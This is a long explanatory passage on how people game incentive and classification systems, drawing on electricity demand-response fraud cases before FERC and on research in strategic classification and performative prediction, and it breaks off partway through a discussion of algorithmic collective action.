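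Setting rider prices and driver pay separately probably makes log-offs a less reliable way to raise pay, since a shortage that raises the rider's price doesn't necessarily raise the driver's pay by as much. But Binns and colleagues didn't measure log-offs, and their drivers were volunteers. Separate pricing also doesn't by itself remove the opportunity to gain from log-offs. Uber was already using it when Garg and Nazerzadeh described the company's additive surge, and the app still showed drivers a map of how much extra they could earn in each area.

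Drivers in the EU should soon know more about how platforms set pay and dispatch rides. According to Wang and Fielbaum, the Platform Work Directive's disclosure rules cover both, and member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026.

However, drivers can coordinate a log-off without knowing how the platform calculates pay. Yu and colleagues point out that once a group has agreed when to leave and return, it needs only the current surge as a signal, and the app displays that. A platform could hide the figure, but drivers elsewhere would then have less reason to come during a real shortage.

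## Paying for reduced electricity use: inflated baselines and invented resources

Electricity customers can profit by making their demand look higher than it is, much as drivers who log off together make supply look scarcer than it is. Demand response programs pay customers to use less electricity, but the operator can only estimate how much less they used. Some customers have inflated that estimate, and some companies have sold savings in the name of people who knew nothing about it.

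### Why nobody can observe a baseline

The usual payment is

payment = reward × (baseline − actual use)

The baseline is an estimate of how much electricity the customer would have used without the program. If the reward is $0.50 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a household that uses 2 kWh in an hour against a baseline of 5 kWh receives $1.50.

The meter records the 2 kWh the household used, but the 5 kWh is an estimate of what it would have used without the program, which no meter can measure. The household may have switched off its air conditioning and sat in the heat, or it may have been on holiday and would have used 2 kWh anyway. It gets $1.50 in both cases. In *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) describe this as unfair to the people who put up with some discomfort.

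Most operators estimate the baseline by averaging a customer's consumption on recent days. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020), PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern US, averages the highest four of the last five weekdays. New York's operator averages the highest five of the last ten, and California's averages all ten. None of these methods uses a learned model. A learned forecast might account for the weather better, but it would still train on consumption that the customer controls.

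Baselines based on averages can be badly wrong even when everyone is honest. Wang and Tang cite a case study in which baseline errors alone led a utility to pay out at least half its revenue in rebates. When a baseline is too low, customers who make a real effort earn little and tend to leave.

### When waste pays

Suppose a program sets a household's 6 p.m. baseline by averaging its use at that hour over the last ten ordinary days. On one of those days, the household runs an empty oven for the hour and wastes 1 kWh, which costs $0.10. Its baseline rises by 0.1 kWh, which adds $0.05 to its payment for each event that covers that hour. Days with events don't enter the average, so the wasteful day keeps counting until ten more ordinary days have passed. If the household is paid for five such events in that time, it earns an extra $0.25 from $0.10 of wasted electricity.

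More generally,

gain per wasted kWh = reward × (event hours affected) ÷ (days in the average) − price of power

With these figures, the household breaks even at two event hours and loses $0.05 with only one. The trick therefore works best in programs that call events often and for customers who can predict a heat wave.

Real customers also get some comfort from extra consumption. Wang and Tang modelled a household that weighs this comfort against its bill and its future rebates. They proved that, compared with what it would use without the rebate program, the household does best to use at least as much power on ordinary days and no more on event days. Since most days are ordinary days, the program can raise consumption most of the time.

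They then simulated the household with data from one apartment over 93 weekdays, with events on about 30% of them. Higher rebates led to more inflation. Inflation almost disappeared when the rebate was $0.06, half the retail price, and the baseline averaged all seven recent days instead of only the highest few. But the simulated household could choose between only ten levels of consumption, so the model may have missed small amounts of inflation. A rebate that low also gives people little reason to switch anything off.

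Some programs compare consumption during an event with consumption just before it. This accounts for the day's weather but is much easier to exploit. If the household wastes 1 kWh in each of the two hours before a five-hour event, it spends $0.20, raises its baseline by 1 kWh for the whole event and earns an extra $2.50. It doesn't have to guess when the event will be, because the operator has just announced it.

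California's operator, CAISO, combines the two methods. It scales the ten-day average up or down by at most 20%, according to consumption in the hours before the event. Muthirayan and colleagues calculate that every customer in their model would push the adjustment up to this limit. The cap is useful, but the operator can still overpay by more than 20%. A household that cuts its use from 5 kWh to 2.5 kWh has saved 2.5 kWh. If it inflates its baseline to 6 kWh, the operator pays for 3.5 kWh, which is 40% too much.

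A baseline taken from similar customers outside the program would be harder to inflate, because a participant's own waste wouldn't affect it. Muthirayan and colleagues note that researchers have found such control groups more accurate than averages, but that control groups require extra metering. They work better for apartments than for a paper mill, which may have no similar customer to compare it with.

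### A stadium and two paper mills

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, has pursued cases involving both inflated baselines and invented resources. Its documents differ in legal weight because some record settlements, some record the commission's own findings, and others contain only allegations by its staff.

In the best-known case, which ended in a settlement, PJM declared a grid emergency on September 24, 2010, that would start two hours later. The lights then came on at Camden Yards, Baltimore's baseball stadium, even though the Orioles weren't playing, and witnesses in the city told PJM. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains that one of PJM's baseline methods compared consumption during an event with consumption in the two hours before it. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise, the company that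 had enrolled them, told them in 2009 to turn on everything they could before an event.

In 2010, PJM noticed the odd consumption from the lights and paid nothing for it, and the stadium still met its commitment in that year's three emergencies. The improper profit came from the year before, when Enerwise promised a cut of 4.6 megawatts (MW). The cut depended on two backup generators running together, which Enerwise knew they could not do reliably. For a test in August 2009, Enerwise sent an engineer to keep both running, and the stadium raised its consumption beforehand.

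FERC put Enerwise's unjust profit at $20,726. The company agreed to return it with interest, pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

The case of Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, led to findings by the commission itself. New England's grid operator ran a program in which customers offered a day ahead to cut their use. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how Lincoln turned a few days of extra purchases into six months of income:

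1. The program set a new customer's baseline from its first five business days. On those days in July 2007, Lincoln ran one of its own generators about 3 MW below normal from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and bought the difference from the grid. Its purchases rose from about 16 MW to 19 MW, at an extra cost of about $10,000.
2. Lincoln then ran the generator normally again, so its purchases fell back. Measured against the new baseline, this looked like a reduction.
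3. On almost every working day, it offered to cut its use the next day for $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the program allowed. Market prices were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted.
4. The program left any day with an accepted offer out of the rolling average, on the theory that a customer who is cutting back is not consuming normally. The baseline therefore barely moved.

By February 2008, Lincoln's baseline had fallen only from 19.4 MW to 17.7 MW. The operator had paid $445,901. Lincoln received $379,016 of this, and Constellation, the company that had enrolled it, kept the rest. FERC found that Lincoln had neither reduced its consumption nor increased its own generation in return for the money. Lincoln had also checked with Constellation in July and August 2007 that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. FERC ordered Lincoln to return its share with interest and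 pay a $5 million penalty.

Leaving event days out of the average makes sense when events are rare and the operator chooses them, but here the customer could make almost every working day an event. The operator later proposed a higher minimum price, so that it would accept fewer offers and baselines would update more often. This directly addressed the freeze, though a customer could still have inflated its first five days.

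FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) sets out similar allegations by its staff against Competitive Energy Services (CES), which advised a larger mill in Rumford, Maine. The mill normally met its needs with its own 110 MW generator. The staff alleged that CES advised the mill to cut generation by 30–40 MW during the five baseline days, which meant buying $120,000 of replacement power, and then to make daily offers at the minimum price.

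According to the staff, New England consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, about 28 times what the replacement power cost. CES received $166,841 of this. The staff proposed that CES return the money and pay a $7.5 million penalty. CES denied breaking the rule and argued that a penalty as large as FERC's guidelines called for would bankrupt it.

### Savings that belonged to someone else

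Inflating a baseline requires a customer who has agreed to take part, but a company can also enroll customers without their knowledge. In December 2024, FERC found that a company called Ketchup Caddy had done this in the market of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US. FERC ordered the company and its chief executive to pay about $27 million. In January 2025, Voltus, a much larger demand response provider, settled allegations that it too had registered customers without their permission. It neither admitted nor denied a violation.

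By far the largest case concerns energy efficiency, meaning savings from better equipment. PJM and MISO hold capacity auctions, which pay companies for promising to supply power, or reduce the need for it, in a future year. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) explains that a company can sell the saving from a product such as an LED bulb if it owns the saving or has a contractual right to control it.

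According to FERC (2026), American Efficient, a North Carolina company, installed no products and had no contracts with the people who bought them. FERC says it paid manufacturers, distributors and retailers pennies or fractions of a penny for sales data, then sold the savings in the auctions. PJM paid the company about $466 million for capacity over more than ten years, plus $27 million for "overperformance" during a winter storm in 2022.

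This case also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If shoppers would have bought the same bulbs anyway, a company that merely buys their receipts has not caused the electricity savings. In April 2026, FERC found that American Efficient had committed fraud and broken both markets' rules. It ordered a $722 million penalty and the return of $410 million in profits, plus interest.

The company denies wrongdoing. According to Camacho (2026), in *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*, the company argued that grid operators repeatedly approved its plans and that investigators ignored key evidence. It also argued that its contracts with manufacturers and stores gave it the right to the savings. A spokesperson told Inside Climate News that FERC's enforcement office shouldn't be allowed to "change the rules after the fact".

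FERC found that the company had hidden how small its payments to stores were, and had not told PJM that the operators in New England and the MISO region had expelled it from their markets. If a court agrees, years of approval will be a much weaker defence, because the operators gave it without knowing the facts.

Troutman Energy Report notes that the company chose a procedure under which FERC must sue in a federal district court to enforce the penalty if it goes unpaid for 60 days. The court would then review both the law and the facts afresh.

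American Efficient has also challenged FERC's enforcement process as unconstitutional. In late 2025, a federal judge in North Carolina rejected its claim that FERC was denying it a jury trial, because the government must win a new trial before it can enforce any penalty, according to Troutman Energy Report. Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional* explains that the ruling was preliminary and the lawsuit continued toward a final one.

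A separate argument concerns the commissioners' independence from the president. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the rule that presidents could dismiss members of agencies such as FERC only for cause, according to Troutman Energy Report. Before the decision, Camacho wrote that it could revive the company's argument, although legal experts considered that unlikely.

Sorg (2026) reported in *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* that the company filed in July 2026. Law360's *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty* puts its estimated liabilities between $1 billion and $10 billion. Consumers may therefore recover only part of the money even if FERC wins in court. An operator that pays for ten years before establishing what it bought can't rely on a later penalty to recover its losses in full.

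### Asking customers for their own baselines

Muthirayan and colleagues propose to let customers state their own baselines, under rules that make exaggeration unprofitable. Their mechanism covers discretionary consumption, the part that a customer would give up for money. Each customer reports how much it expects to use. An aggregator, the company that recruits the customers, then randomly chooses some of them to cut back:

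- A customer the aggregator calls receives reward × (reported baseline − actual use).
- A customer it doesn't call pays penalty × (reported baseline − actual use).

Neither amount can be negative. The second rule is unusual because it charges customers for using less than they reported on days when nobody asked them to cut back.

Suppose power costs $0.10 per kWh, the reward is $0.50, the penalty is $0.10 and the chance of a call is one in ten. A household that will use 5 kWh considers reporting 6. If the aggregator calls, the household earns an extra $0.50, which is worth $0.05 on average. If there is no call, it must pay a $0.10 penalty or spend $0.10 on power it doesn't need, for an average cost of $0.09. Exaggerating therefore costs the household $0.04 on average. Reporting 4 kWh would cost it $0.05 on average in lost rewards and save nothing, because there is no penalty for using more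 than it reported. The household does best to report 5 kWh, whatever its neighbours do.

In general, exaggeration doesn't pay as long as the penalty is at least the retail price and

chance of a call ≤ retail price ÷ (reward + retail price)

With these prices, the limit is one in six. If the aggregator calls more often than that, customers gain most by reporting the largest baseline they can. A harsher penalty doesn't raise the limit, because customers can always avoid the penalty by using more electricity, for example by switching on the oven.

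Lincoln's case shows why random selection matters. The mill priced its offers so low that the operator accepted them almost every day. Under the proposed rules, it would not have been called on most days, and on each of those days it would have owed money for using 16 MW after reporting 19.

But random selection is expensive. An aggregator that can call on each customer only one time in six must recruit about six times as much flexible consumption as it needs. If it offers everyone the same reward, it must also pay enough to persuade the most reluctant customer it recruits.

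To lower the reward, the full mechanism also asks each customer what a kWh is worth to them. It works as follows:

1. The aggregator sorts customers into groups. Each group has enough cheap members to meet the target and enough others in reserve to replace any of them.
2. It picks a group at random, with lower odds for groups that would cost more.
3. Within that group, it calls the customers with the lowest reported values until their baselines add up to the target.
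4. It works out whom it would have called if a given customer had been absent. That customer's reward is the highest value reported by anyone on that list, minus the retail price.

Suppose the target reduction is 10 kWh and four households in a group each have a baseline of 5 kWh. A kWh is worth $0.30, $0.40, $0.60 and $0.80 to them, respectively, and the retail price is $0.10. The aggregator calls the first two. If either were absent, the third would take its place, so each receives $0.60 − $0.10 = $0.50 per kWh.

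As with VCG payments, the value a customer reports affects whether it gets a call but not how much it earns. If the third household claimed a value of $0.35 to get a call, it would replace the second, whose value of $0.40 would then set the third household's reward at $0.30. The third household would give up power worth $0.60, save $0.10 on its bill and receive $0.30, losing $0.20 per kWh.

In one example with typical prices for a Californian utility, Muthirayan and colleagues estimate that this mechanism costs $0.84 for each kWh of reduction, including recruitment. Asking only for baselines and paying everyone the same reward costs $1.51. The lowest possible cost for a mechanism of this kind is $0.71.

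### When customers don't know what they will use

Muthirayan and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a customer whatever the others report. The proof assumes that customers act alone, don't know how the aggregator forms the groups, and value each kWh equally until they have all they want. Most importantly, it assumes that customers know exactly how much they will use.

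The last assumption is doubtful for most households, and the incentive to be honest depends on it. Suppose a household is equally likely to want 4 or 6 kWh, depending on the weather, and finds out only after it has reported. With the prices above and a one-in-ten chance of a call, reporting 6 instead of the average of 5 still earns an extra $0.05 on average. But it now costs only an extra $0.045, because the household owes nothing on the evenings when it uses 6, so exaggerating is slightly profitable. The aggregator could restore the incentive to report the average only by changing the rewards or the odds of a call, and the right odds depend on how uncertain each household is about its use.

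Muthirayan and colleagues suggest that customers could report a forecast and how much it changes with temperature, and they leave more general uncertainty to later work. Bharadwaj Satchidanandan, Mardavij Roozbehani and Munther Dahleh address that uncertainty with a two-stage mechanism. A day ahead, customers report only the probabilities of different levels of consumption and cost. The next day, they report an actual baseline only if the operator calls on them. The payments extend VCG with a penalty for customers whose later reports depart from their earlier ones.

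The two-stage version is more realistic because it lets customers be unsure of their future consumption. It is also harder for them, since few households could state the odds that they will use a given amount of electricity. One evening's consumption isn't enough to show that a customer's stated odds were false, so this version seems best suited to customers who take part often. Industrial sites with energy managers could probably handle both designs. Wang and Tang argue that a similar self-reporting contract may burden customers and that its assumptions are too simple for real programs.

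### Real tests and their burden on honest providers

MISO used to accept mock tests, in which a provider could go through the procedure without anyone using less power. To guard against invented resources, it has moved toward tests that require a real reduction. These are a good defence against the kind of fraud FERC found at Ketchup Caddy, because people who don't know they are enrolled won't switch anything off.

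A test that requires a real reduction in consumption can still mislead. The Baltimore stadium passed such a test with Enerwise in 2009, but PJM let companies schedule their own one-hour tests, so Enerwise could have an engineer on site and the stadium could raise its consumption beforehand. Tests would be better evidence if the operator chose the time and used a baseline that the customer couldn't inflate at short notice.

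Failing a test must also carry a penalty. Under PJM's 2009 rules, a company that fell short had to pay 120% of the revenue tied to the shortfall. A provider with nothing to offer would therefore have a net loss equal to 20% of its revenue if it was certain to be tested. If PJM had tested only half of all providers, such a provider would have kept 40% of its revenue on average, and the penalty would have had to exceed 200% to make the fraud unprofitable.

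Honest providers pay for this deterrence too. Suppose a factory's equipment fails one time in ten. Any penalty large enough to make an empty promise unprofitable will cost the factory at least a tenth of its revenue on average, whatever mix of frequent tests and heavy fines the operator uses. The factory may also have to stop production for tests. If these costs exceed its profit from demand response, it will leave, and the grid will lose a resource that usually works.

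In October 2026, FERC approved tougher MISO penalties for demand-side resources that fail to perform (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*). Two of its members raised the same concern, urging the parties to watch whether the rules drive out resources that perform well, including generators and batteries on customers' own premises.

Some of PJM's older rules could reduce the burden of testing. PJM required a test only if no emergency had occurred in the area by mid-August, so providers that had already responded to a real emergency didn't also have to take a test. Under certain conditions, it also let a provider retest customers that had failed.

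PJM also let extra reductions by one customer make up for another's shortfall in the same area. This helps an honest provider with hundreds of customers, which can predict some failures and enrol a few spare customers to cover them. A provider with only two or three factories gets much less protection. Pooling makes it easier to hide a customer that can't deliver, so an operator that allows pooling still needs meter data for each site.

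## Detecting gaming when people adapt to the detector

The Baltimore stadium and the Lincoln paper mill both bought extra power just when the operator was measuring their baselines. Any rule that uses people's data to make decisions about them gives them a reason to change that data, even if the rule is meant to catch cheats. Strategic classification is the study of such rules, called classifiers, when people can change their features (the data the classifier uses) to get a better decision.

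### A game with a leader and followers

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game in which the coordinator moves first. It publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to people it accepts and 0 to everyone else. A person with true features x then chooses which features y to show, so as to maximize

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The others make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if its cost is less than 1, and otherwise change nothing. (Hardt and colleagues count rejection as −1, so their cutoff is 2.) The coordinator looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

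Suppose a ride-hailing platform lets drivers use an airport pickup zone if their reliability score is at least 70. It has 1,000 drivers, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the 300 above 70 are reliable. Access is worth 1 to each driver, and faking a point costs 0.1, perhaps because it takes a few sham trips booked by friends. The 100 unreliable drivers within 10 points of the threshold will therefore fake their scores and get in.

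If the platform raises the threshold to 80, those 100 drivers would each have to spend more than 1 to qualify, so they give up. But an honest driver with a score of 75 must now spend 0.5 to qualify. The platform makes no mistakes, but only because 100 reliable drivers also inflate their scores.

| Threshold | Unreliable drivers who get in | Reliable drivers who must inflate their scores | What reliable drivers spend in total |
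|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A threshold above 80 would be worse for everyone. At 85, reliable drivers with scores below 75 would no longer find it worthwhile to get in, and the higher threshold wouldn't stop any more fakers because 80 already keeps them all out.

### The social cost of strict rules

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a rule's social burden as the average, over everyone who deserves acceptance, of each person's lowest cost of getting accepted. In the example, the burden is 0 at a threshold of 70, about 0.04 at 75 and about 0.17 at 80. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a coordinator can't improve on the ordinary threshold's accuracy without raising this burden.

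The coordinator should still address gaming. Moving from 70 to 75 stops 50 fakers and adds 12.5 to the burden on reliable drivers, while moving from 75 to 80 stops another 50 and adds 37.5. A platform that cares about both may reasonably settle somewhere in between.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If raising a score by one point costs part-time drivers 0.15 because they complete fewer trips, it costs too much for those with true scores between 70 and about 73 to reach 80, even though they are reliable. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap in burden between such groups widens as the threshold rises. They also examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A stricter threshold would therefore burden Black borrowers more. The scores were real, but they had to assume the cost of raising one.

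### When a rule changes the data it learns from

Many companies would skip this analysis and just retrain the classifier on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, drivers may take other roads because of a traffic forecast, and people may change their behaviour to avoid a detector.

Suppose the airport platform starts with a threshold of 70 and later finds out which drivers were reliable. It finds 100 drivers bunched at exactly 70, all unreliable, so it raises the threshold to 71. The drivers now bunched at 71 include 90 unreliable ones and 10 reliable ones, so raising it again still looks worthwhile. At 75, half of the bunched drivers are reliable, and raising the threshold no longer seems to help. The platform stops retraining there, although a threshold of 80 would make no mistakes.

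Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of solution. Let D(θ) be the data that people produce in response to a rule θ:

- A stable rule has the lowest error of any rule on its own data, D(θ).
- An optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule θ′ is judged on the data it would itself produce, D(θ′).

In the example, 75 is stable and 80 is optimal. Retraining can find only stable rules, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

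Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable rule, close to an optimal one, under two main conditions. A small change in the rule must cause only a small change in the data, and the error measure must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. A hard threshold judged by its number of mistakes doesn't meet these conditions, so retraining in the example can stop five points short of the best rule. Their experiment started from real data but simulated how people would respond.

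Stopping short of the optimal threshold can be better for the people being judged, though. In the example, the stable threshold puts a quarter as much burden on reliable drivers as the optimal one does. Milli and colleagues similarly argue in favour of equilibrium rules that they impose a lower social burden than the most accurate rule.

### Hiding the rule

The platform could also keep its threshold secret. If drivers knew nothing about it, a threshold of 70 would admit all the reliable drivers and no one else. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

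Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a company that designs a strict rule for well-informed people and then hides it. They define the price of opacity as

error rate when people have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Keeping the rule secret can do a lot of harm even when people guess it well. Suppose the airport threshold is 80 but drivers believe it is 79. Reliable drivers with scores from 70 to 79 inflate them only to 79, and those between 79 and 80 do nothing because they think they are already in. The platform rejects both groups, which together make up 100 of the 300 reliable drivers, all of whom would have got in if the platform had published its rule.

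Ghalme and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 loan applications to the lending site Prosper. In their simulation, applicants inferred the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, about half of the creditworthy ones who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the hidden one. People with few contacts on the site were especially vulnerable. One applicant would have been approved on her true record, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused as well.

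This is good evidence against hiding a strict rule, which works only if deserving people know what to aim for. It is weaker evidence against hiding a lenient one, and Ghalme and colleagues note that hiding a rule can reduce errors (a negative "price of opacity"). Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found that hiding a fixed rule can work well while people act alone, but that the advantage disappears once they pool a few observations. Drivers who wait in the same car park and read the same forums can easily share what they observe.

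Hiding a rule that changes over time can also lead the coordinator to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who can see only past rules, like students who aim for last year's admission cutoff. In the worst case, the coordinator makes many times more mistakes than it would if it published the current rule. One of the multipliers is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each rule relative to the one that followed it, so a γ of 0.9 makes the multiplier ten. This result is theoretical and covers only the worst case, but it fits the Manhattan simulation, where disclosing the better of two repositioning policies left the platform no worse off.

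### Making the decision partly random

Randomness can remove the reason to fake even when the rule is public. Suppose the airport platform announces that a driver's chance of access rises steadily from 0 at a score of 65 to 1 at 75. An extra point then adds 0.1 to the chance of access and costs 0.1 to fake, so nobody gains by faking. On average, 12.5 unreliable drivers get in, 12.5 reliable drivers are kept out, and nobody spends anything on faking. If each mistake counts as a cost of 1, the total loss is 25, compared with 50 for a fixed threshold of 80.

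*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proves a general version of this for decisions based on a single score. Under simple assumptions about the cost of changing a score, the rule that best balances accuracy against what deserving people spend on changing theirs gives nobody a reason to change their score.

Braverman and Garg also identify two serious obstacles to using a lottery. First, once nobody is faking, the platform would do better to break its promise and admit exactly the drivers above 70, and if drivers expect this, they will start faking again. Second, the law may require the same decision for people with identical records. Even where it doesn't, a driver with a score of 72 will be understandably angry to lose out to one with 68. Braverman and Garg suggest that deliberately noisy measurements could have a similar effect to a lottery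 and would be easier for an institution to commit to.

Geary and Gouk study a coordinator that picks one of several rules at random for each decision. People know the possible rules and the odds, but not which rule they will face. The airport platform could judge some drivers by their cancellations and others by their complaints, so a faker would have to improve both records or improve one and risk being judged by the other. The best mix can't do worse than the best single rule, since always using one rule counts as a mix. In a constructed example, mixing two rules cut the error rate from 61% to 50%. In tests on three datasets with simulated gaming, a mix of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little.

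Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) prove in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that randomizing can reduce mistakes over a short run of decisions, but that in the long run it can't beat the limit that applies to fixed methods. They also recommend announcing the rule the coordinator has drawn before people respond, whereas Geary and Gouk's method works because people don't know which rule was drawn.

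The two papers disagree partly because they aim for different guarantees. Hutton and colleagues protect the coordinator against the worst possible sequence of people, while Geary and Gouk minimize average error in a population where the coordinator already knows how hard it is for people to game the system. A platform with years of data on its drivers is probably closer to the second case, at least until someone finds an easier way to game it.

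### Checking claims instead of raising the bar

All these methods assume that the coordinator can't tell a true score from a faked one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits. In their model, faking a feature doesn't pay if

chance of detection × what a caught faker loses ≥ what faking saves over the best honest option

In the paper's example, getting a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and being caught faking is worth −1, so being caught instead of getting the loan is a loss of 2. The applicant can qualify by earning a credential for 0.6 or by faking a statement of assets for 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss from faking is 0.1, and the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected loss is 0.8, and the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at a detection rate of 20%, where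 the expected loss equals the 0.4 saved by faking.

Audits let the coordinator keep a lenient threshold. If they stop people from faking a score of 70, an honest driver who scores 75 can qualify without extra effort. But audits produce false positives, so checking more than necessary harms honest people without deterring anyone else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that total welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to stop gaming.

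They also find that a company and a public-minded planner would choose different audits. Checking 10% of claims and imposing a loss of 4 deters gaming as much as checking 40% and imposing a loss of 1. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and a large loss, because checks cost it money, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and a small loss.

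### Rewarding real improvement

Only some ways of raising a score make a person more deserving. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that knows children do better when their parents own many books. If the school used book ownership to choose pupils, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that use only causal features, which directly affect the outcome. For example, cancelling fewer trips makes a driver more reliable, while having an old account doesn't. If the airport score measured only things like cancellations, the 100 drivers scoring between 60 and 70 could get in only by becoming reliable, and the platform would gain 100 good drivers.

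Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a rule based on causal features makes no mistakes whenever people care about the decision more than a certain amount. The most demanding assumption is that anyone can make up for a hidden disadvantage with a limited amount of effort. The rule also ignores other features that would have helped to predict the outcome. The experiments used only synthetic data.

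People can still fake a causal feature. Income affects whether someone can repay a loan, but applicants can exaggerate it. The coordinator therefore needs a feature that affects the outcome and is hard to falsify. In demand response, a surprise test with a sound baseline comes close, because a customer can pass only by using less power.

If raising a score makes people somewhat more deserving, the coordinator should be less strict than if every change were fake. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove that for a single score, the best threshold in this case lies between the ordinary one and the one designed to stop gaming, which means between 70 and 80 in the airport example. They assume that people who reach a new score become as qualified as those who had it all along. That is plausible when people raise their score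 by taking a training course, but not when they do it by filling an attic with books.

### Screening people repeatedly

Faking improvement is often easier than improving, so a single test tends to encourage faking. The coordinator can change this by testing people regularly, because real improvement lasts from one test to the next.

Suppose a driver is five points short of the threshold and the platform checks scores every month. Faking takes 0.1 units of effort a point, or 0.5 units every month. Improving takes 0.3 units a point, or 1.5 units in the first month. The driver then slips back one point a month without further effort, so staying at the threshold takes 0.3 units in each later month. After six months, both approaches have taken 3.0 units, and from then on improving takes less in total.

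Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, develop this idea for a series of increasingly difficult tests. Each test can promote people, demote them, or leave them where they are if the result is unclear. They show that if the thresholds rise in small enough steps, people who never game can do better in the long run than people who never improve, even though gaming is easier each time. With badly chosen thresholds, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels by gaming.

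The evidence comes from theory and simulation. The incentive works only for people who expect to stay, so a driver who plans to work for two months would still do better by faking.

### When one person's gaming affects others

The airport example treats the cost of faking a point as fixed. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* that the rule itself helps set this cost. When a rule makes a feature valuable, people want to buy it, and competition among buyers and sellers determines the price, as in the market for $10 queue skips at JFK.

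Cheaper fakes can hurt honest people most. If sellers cut the cost of faking a point to 0.05, drivers can afford to fake up to 20 points, and the platform needs a threshold of 90 to keep the unreliable ones out. The 200 reliable drivers between 70 and 90 then spend 100 in total on fake points to reach it, twice as much as before, even though each point costs half as much. A seller with a large supply of fake accounts might cut the price further.

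People can also harm one another directly, for example when a faker takes the last space in the pickup zone. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) shows that under certain assumptions such a contest has only one equilibrium, and that a coordinator can learn a rule that works well in it. The result doesn't cover groups that plan their gaming together.

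### Tests with real data and real people

None of these studies tested its proposals on a working road network, power grid or ride-hailing platform. The most realistic tests simulated gaming on real records. Hardt and colleagues used spam reviews from a Brazilian social network and estimated how hard it would be for spammers to change them. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and those estimates were wrong. That is encouraging, but a real spammer might have found a trick the researchers hadn't thought of.

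A few experiments with real people cast doubt on the assumption that they calculate correctly when responding to a classifier. In the user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants chose poorly even after being told how much each feature counted. In *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a model that allowed for psychological biases was better than one that assumed rationality at predicting people's choices in experiments on hiring and medical treatment.

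Such mistakes make strict thresholds riskier in practice than in theory. With a threshold of 80, a reliable driver who scores 75 has to realize they need five more points and find the easiest way to gain them. If the driver puts the effort into the wrong feature, the platform will reject someone it meant to accept. With a threshold of 70 and occasional checks, the same driver already scores high enough.

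## Coordinated resistance, penalties and the right to contest them

Research on strategic classification mostly deals with people who respond to a rule individually. One driver's records are too small a part of the data a platform learns from to change the rule, but a group of drivers can sometimes change it. In algorithmic collective action, a group coordinates its behaviour or data to change what an algorithm does. Platforms tend to see this as cheating, while many drivers see it as bargaining. The disagreement matters because a platform can close the account of anyone it considers a cheat.

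### How a small group can change a learned system

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied a firm that trains a classifier on its users' data. A group wants the classifier to give a certain label, such as "highly qualified", to anyone whose data contain a signal, such as an unusual mark in a résumé. To teach it this link, members add the signal to their own data and change their own label to the target. The group's success rate S is the share of people who would get the target label if they added the signal. It satisfies

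S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

- α is the share of users in the group.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
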